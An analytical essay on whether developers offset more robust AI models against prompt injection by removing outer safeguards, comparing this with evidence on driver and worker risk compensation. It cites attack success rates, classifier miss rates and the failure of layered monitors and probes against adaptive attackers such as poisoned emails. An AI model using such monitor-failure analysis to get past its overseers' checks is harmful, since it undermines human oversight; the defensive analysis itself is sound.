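A model that ignores a fake invoice once will probably ignore the same invoice the next nine times, so ten attempts at one scenario provide less evidence than ten independent attempts. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario, the 720 attempts provide about as much evidence as 720 ÷ (1 + 9ρ) independent ones.

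| Correlation within a scenario | Independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Anthropic's browser test suggests that the correlation between attempts in the same scenario is far from zero. Without safeguards, about 48 of 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Independent successes would have been spread across about 40 of the 129 scenarios, but these all fell within 11. Allowing for this correlation, the upper bound for a test of this kind is probably well above 0.4%.

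Trajectory Labs' test is also weak evidence for auto mode. With every approval check off and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the drop to zero with auto mode could easily be luck. The browser test, in which auto mode cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 3.70% to zero, is much better evidence that the safeguards have an effect.

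These statistical bounds hold only if future attacks resemble those in the test. Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios hidden from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have trained the model on them. But attackers look for different kinds of attacks as soon as the old ones stop working.

### The break-even rule

Let q be the chance that an attack gets past the model, and r the chance that an attack which has passed the model then gets past the outer layer too. Before an upgrade, an attack succeeds with probability q(old) × r. If the developer upgrades and drops the layer, it succeeds with probability q(new). Dropping the layer therefore leaves the developer worse off than before the upgrade if:

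q(old) ÷ q(new) < 1 ÷ r

The left side is how many times more robust the new model is than the old one, and the right side is how many times the layer reduced successful attacks. If the layer stops nine attacks in ten, the new model has to be ten times as robust as the old one to make up for losing it.

In Gray Swan's figures, q falls from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, where an "attack" means a campaign of up to 15 attempts. The new model is therefore 2.75 times as robust. This example compares two layers. One is a well-configured sandbox that stops 90% of the attacks that get past the model. The other stops 13.6%, the share of planted dangerous commands that paid testers caught at approval prompts in an Anthropic experiment. Both values are only illustrative, because the 90% is invented and the planted commands weren't prompt injections.

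| Chance that an attack succeeds | Layer stops 90% | Layer stops 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Old model with the layer | 0.55% | 4.75% |
| New model with the layer | 0.20% | 1.73% |
| New model without the layer | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Risk compared with before the upgrade | 3.6 times as high | 58% lower |
| Offset | 514% | 9% |

A developer who switches to a much better model but drops the strong layer becomes 3.6 times as likely to suffer a successful attack as before. Dropping the weak layer hardly matters, and might well be worth it if the prompts were wasting hours every week.

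Keeping the layer alongside the new model would be safer still, whichever layer it is. The break-even rule only identifies when an upgrade raises risk overall. A developer can pass that test and still give up protection that is easy to keep, since dropping the strong layer makes the new model's risk ten times what it could have been.

The weak-layer result also assumes that the agent encounters as many attacks as before. Without prompts, the developer might leave the agent running all night, and it would read more web pages. If it encountered about 2.4 times as many attacks, the 58% reduction would be gone. This seems quite likely, because running agents for longer is the main reason to remove prompts.

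The rule can also account for damage if the developer defines r as the share of expected harm that gets through the layer. If a sandbox lets half of the attacks through but reduces their average damage by 80%, r is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the sandbox reduces expected harm as much as a layer that stops 90% of attacks outright.

### Which ratio to believe

The rule needs only the ratio between the two models' rates, which is helpful because a harder test may raise both. Unfortunately, the ratio varies too. Anthropic's July results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, both without safeguards and with extended reasoning on, give these break-even points:

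| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Times more robust | Dropping a layer does net harm if it stops more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | 2.8 | 64% |
| Coding, share of attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% | 12.6 | 92% |
| Coding, scenarios broken at least once | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 1.8 | 43% |
| Graphical interface, share of attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% | 13.2 | 92% |
| Browser, share of attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% | 8.5 | 88% |

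The two coding rows come from the same experiment. Judged by the share of attempts that succeed, a developer could drop a layer that stops 90% of attacks and end up slightly safer than before. But dropping that layer makes the risk almost six times as high when measured by the share of scenarios in which a persistent attacker ever gets in. The share of attempts is more relevant to a developer facing a stream of careless, automated attacks, while the scenario figure matters more if the developer's agents guard something valuable enough to attract a patient attacker.

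The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5. Even if every attempt against the previous model succeeded, Opus 5 would be only about 1.1 times as robust against that attacker. Switching to Opus 5 and dropping a layer that stops more than about 9% of such attacks would therefore raise the overall risk.

The layer's effectiveness also depends on the attacks, so a single value of r, like a single value of q, summarizes only one set of attacks. By the November 2025 figures, Anthropic's improved browser safeguards stopped about 82% of the attacks that got past Opus 4.5. On the later test, the strongest safeguards from that period stopped only about 5%. Probes stopped about 80% of the stronger Shade's attacks that got past Opus 5.

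Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, ran the only independent check of the auto mode classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, it missed 7% of the attacks. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real traffic, and the attacks were not all prompt injections. Taken at face value, though, a 7% miss rate makes the classifier worth as much as a 14-fold improvement in the model, which is more than any ratio in the table. On these figures, upgrading from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 does not justify turning off the classifier.

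### Misjudged robustness

Developers decide which defenses to keep based on how robust they believe a model is. Suppose a firm runs Opus 4.8 in a browser, where 31.5% of attacks get past the model, and the firm's own filter stops 90% of those. Its risk per attack is 3.15%. The firm then reads that Opus 5 has an attack success rate of zero, so it upgrades and removes the filter as pointless. But that rate was measured with Anthropic's safeguards, which the firm doesn't have. Its risk per attack is now 3.70%, about 17% higher than before, even though Opus 5 is far more robust than Opus 4.8.

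The firm's calculation here was correct, but its figure for q(new) was wrong. In general, a firm raises its risk by mistake when it drops a layer because it believes q(new) is below q(old) × r, but the true value is above it. A stronger existing layer makes q(old) × r smaller, so the model's robustness has to be overstated by more to change the decision. But a reported zero is low enough to change it for any layer, and the firms with the strongest layers then lose the most protection, while a firm with a weak layer loses little by misreading a system card.

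Developers can also underrate an outer defense. A sandbox that blocks one outgoing connection a month seems to do little for the hours spent maintaining it. If its owner never checks whether those connections were attacks, the sandbox will seem to have done nothing.

### When failures go together

In the break-even rule, r is the chance that an attack that has passed the model also passes the layer. Developers will often know only the layer's pass rate across all attacks, which can be very different. Suppose a filter stops 90% of 1,000 attacks overall, but only 60% of the 55 that get past Opus 4.8, because those are the cleverest. Then 22 attacks succeed, four times the 5.5 that a developer would expect from multiplying the overall rates.

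This correlation makes dropping the filter less harmful, because the filter was adding less protection than the developer thought. Opus 5 alone would let 20 of the 1,000 attacks through, slightly fewer than the 22 before the upgrade. The correlation could also be negative. For example, a limit on network access may stop the clever attacks that fool a model, because it does not depend on how persuasive the text is.

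Anthropic says its probes and classifier fail independently because the probes examine what comes in and the classifier examines what goes out. Acting at different points makes it harder for one trick to defeat both, but establishing statistical independence would require showing that attacks that fool the probes are no more likely than others to fool the classifier. Experience in other fields gives some reason to doubt that layers fail independently. In Anthropic's July results for coding, the probes barely helped Mythos 5, reducing the rate of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, although they cut the rate for Opus 5 by about two-thirds.

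Failures can also happen at many firms at once. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one poisoned email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent vulnerable to it. If all thousand owners use the same model, they may be safe for months and then all lose their data on the same day. The average number of incidents per firm could be the same as in a more varied market, but customers, insurers and investigators would find it much harder to handle them all at once. Outer layers that differ from firm to firm would make failures less likely to coincide, but that benefit disappears when many firms remove them after the same announcement.

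### When someone else pays

So far we have assumed that the developer wants to minimize total harm. In reality, it compares the cost of maintaining a layer with the share of the harm it would bear itself. An invented example shows why a better model can change that decision for the worse.

A firm's agent faces 100 attacks a year, and each successful attack causes $50,000 of damage. The firm bears a third of the damage and its customers bear the rest. A sandbox that stops 90% of the attacks that get past the model costs $60,000 a year to maintain. With the old model, q, the share of attacks that get past the model, is 5.5%. The sandbox then prevents $82,500 of the firm's losses each year, so the firm keeps it. The new model lowers q to 2.0%, which reduces the prevented losses to $30,000, less than the sandbox costs, so the firm drops it.

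| Yearly cost | Old model, with sandbox | New model, without sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's damage and maintenance | $69,167 | $33,333 |
| Customers' damage | $18,333 | $66,667 |
| Total | $87,500 | $100,000 |

The firm has read every figure correctly and is about $36,000 better off, but its customers have lost about $48,000. If the firm had to pay for all of the damage, the sandbox would still save it $90,000 a year with the new model, so it would keep the sandbox. The problem comes entirely from who pays for the damage, so publishing more accurate attack success rates would not fix it.

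### When even a careful developer offsets everything

A simple economic model shows that a developer who knows the true risks and bears all the losses can still offset the whole benefit of a safer AI model.

Let C be the value that a developer gets from an agent's access and freedom to act, S the safety of the system, and k how much better off the developer would be with no agent than after a disastrous breach. The developer's payoff after the breach is set at zero. More freedom makes a breach more likely and more safety makes it less likely, so suppose that the chance of avoiding one is e^(−C/S). The expected payoff is then:

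e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Increasing C raises the payoff in the good case at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of the good case at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer increases C until these rates are equal, at C = S − k, or uses no agent if S is smaller than k.

If k is zero, C equals S, and the chance of avoiding a breach is e^(−1), about 37%, however safe the system becomes, so the offset is exactly 100%. Wilde predicted the same result, but he assumed that people have a target level of risk. The developer here has no such target and uses a safer agent more because doing so is worthwhile. If k is positive, which is more realistic because most firms would rather have no agent than a catastrophe, each improvement in safety beyond k makes a breach *more* likely.

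That happens because the model lets C grow forever. A real developer eventually runs out of useful things to let the agent do. With k = 1 and a ceiling of 3 on C, the results look like this:

| Safety (S) | Freedom chosen (C) | Chance of avoiding a breach | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
| 8 | 3 | 69% | 2.75 |
| 30 | 3 | 90% | 3.62 |

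At first, safety improvements make breaches more common because they lead the developer to use the agent and then to trust it with more. Once C reaches its ceiling, the developer has no more freedom to give the agent, so further improvements reduce the risk. Flying probably followed a similar path. If airplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Modern passengers have little to gain from a more reckless flight, so extra safety is now mostly not offset by greater risk-taking.

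The exact percentages depend on a formula chosen for its simplicity, so 37% is not a forecast. The offset becomes large when fear of a breach makes a developer do much less with the agent than it would like. A programmer who already runs Claude Code with every check off and full access to the laptop has almost no restraint left to relax, so almost nothing offsets the benefit of a more robust model. A bank that keeps agents away from its payment systems is holding back a great deal. If it connects them because a new model is more robust, the bank's risk could rise sharply even though it has judged the model correctly.

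Anthropic admits that it now routinely gives Claude access it would have refused a year earlier, which suggests that at least some firms are in the bank's position. The model also assumes that firms respond at once. In practice, a firm may take months to approve new access, and in the meantime it gets the full benefit of the more robust AI model.

Overconfidence makes the result worse. If k is zero and a developer believes the system is twice as safe as it is, the developer chooses C = 2S, and the chance of avoiding a breach falls from 37% to about 14%. Doubling the true safety afterwards won't help if the developer still overestimates it by the same factor, because C will double too.

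## How far drivers offset safety measures

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to measure how drivers respond to safety improvements. Their estimates differ widely, partly because drivers respond differently to different devices and partly because many studies could not separate the effect of a device from the kind of driver who buys it.

### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

The rules that Peltzman studied in 1975 required seat belts and, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman related past death rates to economic and other trends, projected what the rates would have been without the rules, and compared the projection with the actual rates. His most confident conclusion, quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety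 regulation has not affected the highway death rate", which amounts to an offset of 100%.

Peltzman's estimate depends entirely on his projection. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. His comparisons between places and his comparisons over time also gave different results for how important some of the factors were.

Leon Robertson, in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to the data and the model. Peltzman had counted motorcyclists among the deaths outside cars. When more people ride motorcycles, more motorcyclists die even if car drivers behave as before, and Peltzman's method would count those deaths as a sign of reckless driving. Robertson changed the model to account for motorcycles and removed several indirect measures that he thought distorted it. The revised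 model showed that the safety rules had reduced deaths, and he found no sign that they had affected pedestrians.

Other economists found smaller offsets. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but much less than the direct benefit of the devices. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or none. Similar methods had therefore produced offsets of 100%, well below 100% and about zero. So many things affect national death rates that changing a few variables in the model can change the estimate a lot. Peltzman's figure is therefore poor evidence for a full offset, though he could still be right that drivers offset some of the benefit.

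### Seat-belt laws

American states introduced seat belt laws for drivers at different times, starting in December 1984, which made a much better test possible. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They also had surveys in which observers at intersections counted how many people wore belts. This let them study the effect of wearing a belt, which is what should make a driver feel safer, and not just the effect of passing a law.

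If belts make people drive less carefully, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die.

Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, using only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had caused. Deaths inside cars fell by about 136 a year nationally for each percentage point that belt use rose, while the change in deaths outside cars was too small to distinguish from zero. A simple comparison between states had suggested that belted drivers took more risks, because states with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars. But people may wear belts because their roads are dangerous, which would produce the same pattern even if belted drivers took no more risks.

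Their figures allow a rough estimate of the offset. In one version of their model, the best estimate is that extra deaths outside the car offset 13% of the lives saved inside it. If we treat the estimate for occupants as exact, the 95% range runs from a 13% addition to the lives saved to an offset of about 40%. In the other version, the best estimate is that slightly fewer people outside cars died. On these numbers, a full offset looks very unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

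A different calculation gives a much larger offset, probably because it starts from too high an expected benefit. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the federal government expected 5,536. By the formula, drivers would have offset 46% to 73% of the benefit, but driving that much more dangerously should have killed many more pedestrians than it did. The government's estimate was probably too high because cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law. They crash less often, so putting them in belts saves fewer lives than a belt's average effectiveness suggests.

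Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the main results and added 22 years of data. They found that laws allowing police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. In most versions of the analysis, deaths outside cars did not change. But when they gave more populous states more weight, the switch to stricter enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions, as would be expected if drivers compensated. The evidence that the laws protect occupants remains solid, but these weighted results slightly weaken the case that drivers did not compensate at all.

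Leonard Evans reached a similar view from older evidence in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*. He put the offset for compulsory belts between −20% and 10%, so belted drivers may have become slightly more careful. In a test-track study he cites, people who started or stopped wearing a belt did not systematically change their speed.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer, and they usually shorten the stopping distance on slippery roads. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes early studies in which drivers braked from a set speed and cars with anti-lock brakes stopped sooner on wet surfaces. From results like these and German crash records, engineers forecast that fitting the brakes to every car in Germany would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. But drivers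 on real roads choose their own speed, which the drivers in these studies did not.

The Munich taxi experiment is the strongest test because the researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, so cautious drivers could not pick the safer cars. The team set out to test Wilde's prediction that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports that they collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

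The results matched Wilde's prediction. The taxis with the new brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no overall difference. The offset was about 100% when measured by the number of crashes, but smaller when measured by harm, because Evans notes that the additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in certain conditions.

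A study can also find "no difference" because it was too small. To be reasonably sure of detecting a 10% reduction, a study needs roughly 1,400 crashes in each group, and a sample of taxi drivers is unlikely to have that many in three years. The Munich experiment is good evidence that drivers changed how they drove, but its estimate of a 100% offset could be far from the true figure.

Norwegian researchers filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely than those without, but did not go faster, perhaps because traffic was too dense. They also changed lanes less often, and fewer of their drivers wore seat belts, but other differences between the drivers or cars could explain both findings. Airbags made no clear difference. The results support the distinction between measures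 that prevent crashes and measures that make them less harmful, though nobody had assigned the brakes or airbags to taxis at random.

American crash records were also disappointing. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, reported that an apparent increase in single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset the advantage of cars with the brakes. Later figures were better. Fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9%, but fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13%, and cars' involvement in nonfatal crashes of all types fell by 6%.

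Faster driving could explain why more cars ran off the road, but so could poor use of the brakes. TRL, a British transport research organization, found that older men and women had more accidents in cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system. One explanation it considered was that younger men are physically better able to operate the brakes. Drivers who never get the benefit of a device cannot cancel it out by driving faster, so some of the apparent offset may not have come from drivers feeling safer.

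Electronic stability control automatically brakes individual wheels when a car begins to slide. Vaa (2013) reports that it seems to reduce every type of accident except those with pedestrians, cyclists or animals. The reduction includes overturning and hitting fixed objects, which Vaa associates with risk compensation in cars with anti-lock brakes. He calls the contrast between the two systems a possible paradox, since both help a driver keep control.

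The difference may be partly due to when drivers encounter each system. Someone can brake hard on a wet road a few times, learn that the car stops sooner, and then leave a smaller gap. Stability control starts working once the car begins to slide, and few drivers make a car slide on purpose, so they have little chance to learn how much faster it would let them take a bend.

### Airbags, race cars and helmets

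Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed individual drivers instead of states or countries. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched the answers with accident records from 1992 to 1996. In that period, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. The researchers accounted for cautious people being more likely to buy the equipment. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they concluded that drivers had used the added safety to make faster trips.

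The estimates are too uncertain to support such a firm conclusion. The best estimate was that airbags reduced the chance of a visible injury by 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 69% reduction to a 29% increase. Winston and colleagues compare the 20% with an official forecast of up to 40%, which gives an offset of 50%. With the same uncertainty, the offset could be anywhere between −73% and 173%.

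Elsewhere they describe the official forecast as a 20% reduction in injuries and up to 40% in *deaths*. If that version is right, airbags performed exactly as engineers expected and drivers offset none of the benefit. The sample contained only 16 accidents with a visible injury or worse, and the data did not include driving speeds. They acknowledge that they could not reject partial or complete offsetting, but they could not reject zero offsetting either.

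NASCAR, the American stock car racing organization, provides cleaner data because its cars are similar, its drivers are all highly skilled, its races mostly take place in dry weather, and nobody can decline the safety equipment (Building Speed, *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*, 2015). Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) used NASCAR data from 1972 to 1993 and found strong support for the idea that drivers race more recklessly in safer cars. In Jayski's *Study* (2007), Nesbit predicted that a new, safer car design would permanently raise the crash rate, even after drivers had got used to it.

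Econlib describes a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of a device that restrains a driver's head and neck. After NASCAR drivers began using it, they had more accidents but almost no serious injuries, so their change in behavior offset little of the device's protection.

Formula One drivers may have fully offset safety improvements. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to trade all added safety for speed. Evans calculates that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 had died at 1,400 times the rate of ordinary American drivers per mile, and doubts that the same process applies to driving to work.

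Studies of helmets don't show a similar pattern. Esmaeilikia and colleagues' 2019 systematic review of bicycle helmets found little or no evidence that wearing one leads to riskier behavior, so Gamble and Walker's laboratory result is an exception. For motorcycles, the best evidence comes from American states that repealed their helmet laws. Evans found that deaths rose by about as much as the drop in helmet use would predict, so riders without helmets did not compensate by riding more carefully.

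Evans also cites a Nigerian state where motorcycle deaths rose from 5 to 18 after a helmet law. This would be an extreme case of net harm if the law caused the increase, but the numbers are tiny, and he points out that better record-keeping could explain it.

### Partial driving automation

A driver with better brakes still does all the driving. Partial automation is closer to a developer using a coding agent, because the system does most of the work and a person is supposed to supervise it. The system steers the car within its lane and controls its speed and distance from the car ahead. It can't handle many ordinary situations, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The driver's attention is an outer defense, and nobody can see when the driver stops providing it.

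Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how that attention changes with experience. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for a month while instruments recorded what they did. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which adds steering.

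At first, the drivers were about as attentive with Pilot Assist or adaptive cruise control as when driving manually. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They handled a phone or took both hands off the wheel more often. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were still about as attentive as when driving manually, or more so.

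A short test would have missed this change. The timing suggests that drivers responded more to weeks of the system working than to a claim about it on the first day. Having to steer may also keep a driver's attention on the road, which would explain why cruise control alone did not have the same effect.

The researchers then repeated the trial with 29 new drivers in three groups. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that two groups were distracted or drove hands-free more often in the second two weeks than in the first two. The third group was often distracted or hands-free from the beginning. Its drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist, according to CleanTechnica's *IIHS Study Highlights Risk Of Using Driver Assistance Technology* (2024). Volvo's software differed between groups, but the researchers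 could not tell whether that explained the difference in behavior.

These samples are very small, and the drivers knew they were in a study. Drivers also choose when to use automation, and may pick easy stretches of road where looking away is less dangerous. Still, every group was more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, which makes a chance result less likely.

A second team gave a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. Reuters' *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports 3,858 warnings to pay attention in just over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* explains that Autopilot at the time judged attention only by a sensor in the steering wheel, so a driver could give the wheel a small tug and go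 back to a phone. The frequent warnings show that the safeguard was active, but it could not detect whether drivers were watching the road.

Distraction is not an offset in itself, because it does harm only when the system needs help. Suppose, for example, that a person driving manually fails to deal with 2 hazards in 1,000. The automation alone fails with 10 in 1,000, and the driver acts as its backup:

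| Driver's state | Share of the system's failures the driver catches | Hazards missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving manually | – | 2 |
| Supervising attentively | 95% | 0.5 |
| Supervising while distracted | 50% | 5 |

The engineers expect a drop from 2 to 0.5, but with the distracted driver the figure rises from 2 to 5, an offset of 300%, even though the system works exactly as designed. If the engineers reduce the system's failures from 10 to 1 in 1,000, even a sleeping driver will be safer than one driving manually. Inattention does the most damage when a system is good enough for people to stop watching but still fails more often than they would.

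Crash data haven't shown that partial automation makes driving either safer or more dangerous. IIHS (2024) and the Highway Loss Data Institute found little evidence that the systems prevent crashes, using records from insurers that cover 85% of American private passenger vehicles. Automatic emergency braking and the warning system sold with it reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 8% in the Nissan Rogue and 13% in BMWs. Adding partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction for the Rogue or the BMWs.

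Insurance records don't show what kind of road a car was on, and these systems are mainly for highways. A real highway benefit could disappear among all the minor accidents in town. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports from 17 states to look at the relevant crashes on highways. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance equipment, the rates of rear-end crashes were:

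| Equipment in the Nissan Rogue | Reduction in rear-end crashes |
|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 49% |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control | 54% |
| The same plus partial automation | 62% |

Much of the apparent benefit of automation in the last row must have come from something else about those cars or their owners, because Cicchino found the same advantage on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would seldom use the automation. Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good ones, and the gap in crash rates was greatest in the dark. In BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to crashes in which the car left its lane.

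Neither data source recorded whether the automation was on when a car crashed. The cars were also between five and eleven years old, so newer systems could be better. But Cicchino cites an earlier comparison of General Motors cars with and without that company's system, which also found no meaningful difference in highway crashes.

This could be a 100% offset, with inattention cancelling whatever safety the automation added. Cicchino suggests that emergency braking may instead already prevent many of the crashes that the automation could prevent, in which case drivers would have had little benefit to offset. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need crash rates for attentive and inattentive drivers with the system switched on.

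A system's design also affects how much drivers do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that people used to systems that switch off when they try to steer were less willing to steer in difficult situations than people used to systems that let them share the steering. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that most of the safeguards meant to keep drivers attentive were not robust enough.

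Full automation avoids the problem by removing the human supervisor. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. Passengers' inattention could not have worsened that record. Waymo had to make the car safe enough without a backup driver, a much higher standard than making it pleasant to supervise.

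### Which improvements drivers use up

Drivers have offset some measures heavily and others hardly at all:

| Measure | What drivers notice in ordinary driving | What they gain by responding | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better acceleration | A faster start | Less waiting at junctions | About 74% of the added margin |
| Anti-lock brakes | Better control when braking | Smaller gaps, less effort | About 100% of crashes in Munich, less of the harm |
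| Compulsory seat belts | The belt, but no change in how the car drives | A little time, if they speed | −20% to 10% |
| Automatic emergency braking | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Unknown, but rear-end crashes fall by up to half |
| Safer Formula One cars, 1963–1973 | How the car performs | A better chance of winning | About 100% |
| Partial automation | Constant help with steering and speed | Rest, or time on the phone | Attention falls, effect on crashes unclear |

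Evans concludes that drivers are very likely to respond to technical changes they can feel, such as better brakes, tires or headlights. He found no measurable response to changes that drivers could not see. He found little evidence of an important response to visible changes that only make a crash less harmful.

His explanation is that people respond more to the chance of something unpleasant than to how unpleasant it would be. A likely $20 fine slows traffic more than a slightly higher chance of death. An ordinary driver hardly expects to crash, so an airbag, which matters only in a crash, affects driving less than better brakes, which change what the car does every day.

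Evidence from Formula One appears to contradict this. Its drivers responded more strongly when the study was limited to changes in how likely a crash was to kill them. But they faced a real possibility of death in every race, one that is only abstract for a commuter. Evans allows for this, saying that a driver would surely be more careful in a car loaded with dynamite that would explode at the slightest impact.

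Drivers need something to gain before they offset a safety improvement, even one they notice. A belted driver who speeds saves a few minutes but risks a fine and a crash that might be fatal despite the belt. A driver using Pilot Assist gets a free hand immediately, and the automation keeps the car in its lane while the driver looks at a phone. This convenience is easier to gain than speed because the driver only has to do less.

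A model's resistance to prompt injection is as hard for a developer to notice as emergency braking is for a driver, but an agent that finishes task after task without help is as noticeable as Pilot Assist. A developer may come to trust the agent for its competence and stop supervising it without having learned anything about its resistance to prompt injection.

People also compensate when conditions get worse. Sweden and Iceland expected more crashes when they switched from driving on the left to the right, but deaths dropped substantially. In the United States, a driver in a collision between two small cars was 2.35 times as likely to be seriously injured or killed as one in a collision between two large cars. Yet after Evans allowed for drivers' ages, collisions between small cars caused 30% fewer injuries and deaths per registered car. Drivers of small cars were apparently careful enough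 to more than offset the extra danger, although cautious people may also be more likely to choose small cars.

### The verdict on risk homeostasis

The Munich crash counts and the Formula One estimates fit Wilde's prediction of a full offset, but the seat belt results do not. Evans collected 24 comparisons of expected and actual changes in safety, which ranged from larger benefits than expected to net harm. Even some of the cases with no measured benefit are poor evidence for homeostasis. Driver education, for example, may never have produced a safety gain for drivers to offset.

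Anderson and colleagues tracked deaths for years after each seat belt law. Laws with strict enforcement reduced the rate of deaths inside cars by about 5% in the first year and by almost 9% after four or more years. Wilde might reply that people need time to adjust, but the benefit should have shrunk over those years if drivers had been returning to their old level of risk.

This argument has a gap, because the belt studies measured deaths per mile, while Wilde's prediction concerns deaths per hour on the road or per head of population. A belt law that reduced deaths per mile by 9% would leave deaths per head unchanged if people then drove about 10% farther. The studies do not directly rule that out, but it would be very strange for a belt law to make people travel that much more. Even then, drivers would at least benefit from the extra trips.

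Differences in death rates over time and between roads are also hard to reconcile with a fixed target level of risk. Evans reports that the American death rate per mile was over 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988, and over 800% higher on some rural roads than on urban interstates. He argues that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours could bring these differences close to zero. He also notes that risk is much higher at intersections than between them, but this is weaker evidence because drivers could accept a dangerous moment and still keep their average risk for the trip near a target.

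The evidence therefore rules out full homeostasis as a general law of driving, unless its defenders let the target level of risk change whenever the death rate does. It doesn't rule out that drivers fully offset the benefit of a particular device, and partial compensation is common. Swedish drivers with studded tires, for example, took a bend faster than drivers with ordinary tires but still had a larger margin against skidding. The British statistician R. J. Smeed had already accepted in 1949 that better roads would lead people to drive faster, but he saw no reason why the number of accidents should stay exactly the same.

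## How far workers and households offset protection

Most drivers choose their own speed without supervision. Developers have training, managers and deadlines, so in some ways they are more like construction workers. Training and supervision might keep workers from taking more risks when they are protected, but pressure to finish the job gives them a reason to take those risks. Researchers have studied this with simulated roofs, questionnaires and accident reports. They have measured risky behavior far more often than injuries, and a large increase in risky behavior can come with only a small loss of safety.

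### A roof with no drop

Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe an experiment in which people installed asphalt shingles in a mixed-reality simulator, which combines virtual scenery with real objects. The participants were 33 students with at least a year of construction experience, according to Purdue University's *With so much safety training, hazard abatement and personal protective equipment*. They stood on a real section of roof, sloped at 27 degrees, and wore 3-D glasses that made them feel they were 20 feet up on a suburban house.

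The students worked at three levels of protection, in random order. At the lowest level they had a hard hat, gloves and knee pads, but nothing to stop a fall. The next level added a fall-arrest system, which catches a worker who falls, and the highest added a guardrail. With more protection, the students stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it more and spent longer where they could fall. Their risk-taking rose by up to 55%. *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies* (Mohammadhasanzadeh, 2020), the lead researcher's dissertation, reports that they also had more near-misses.

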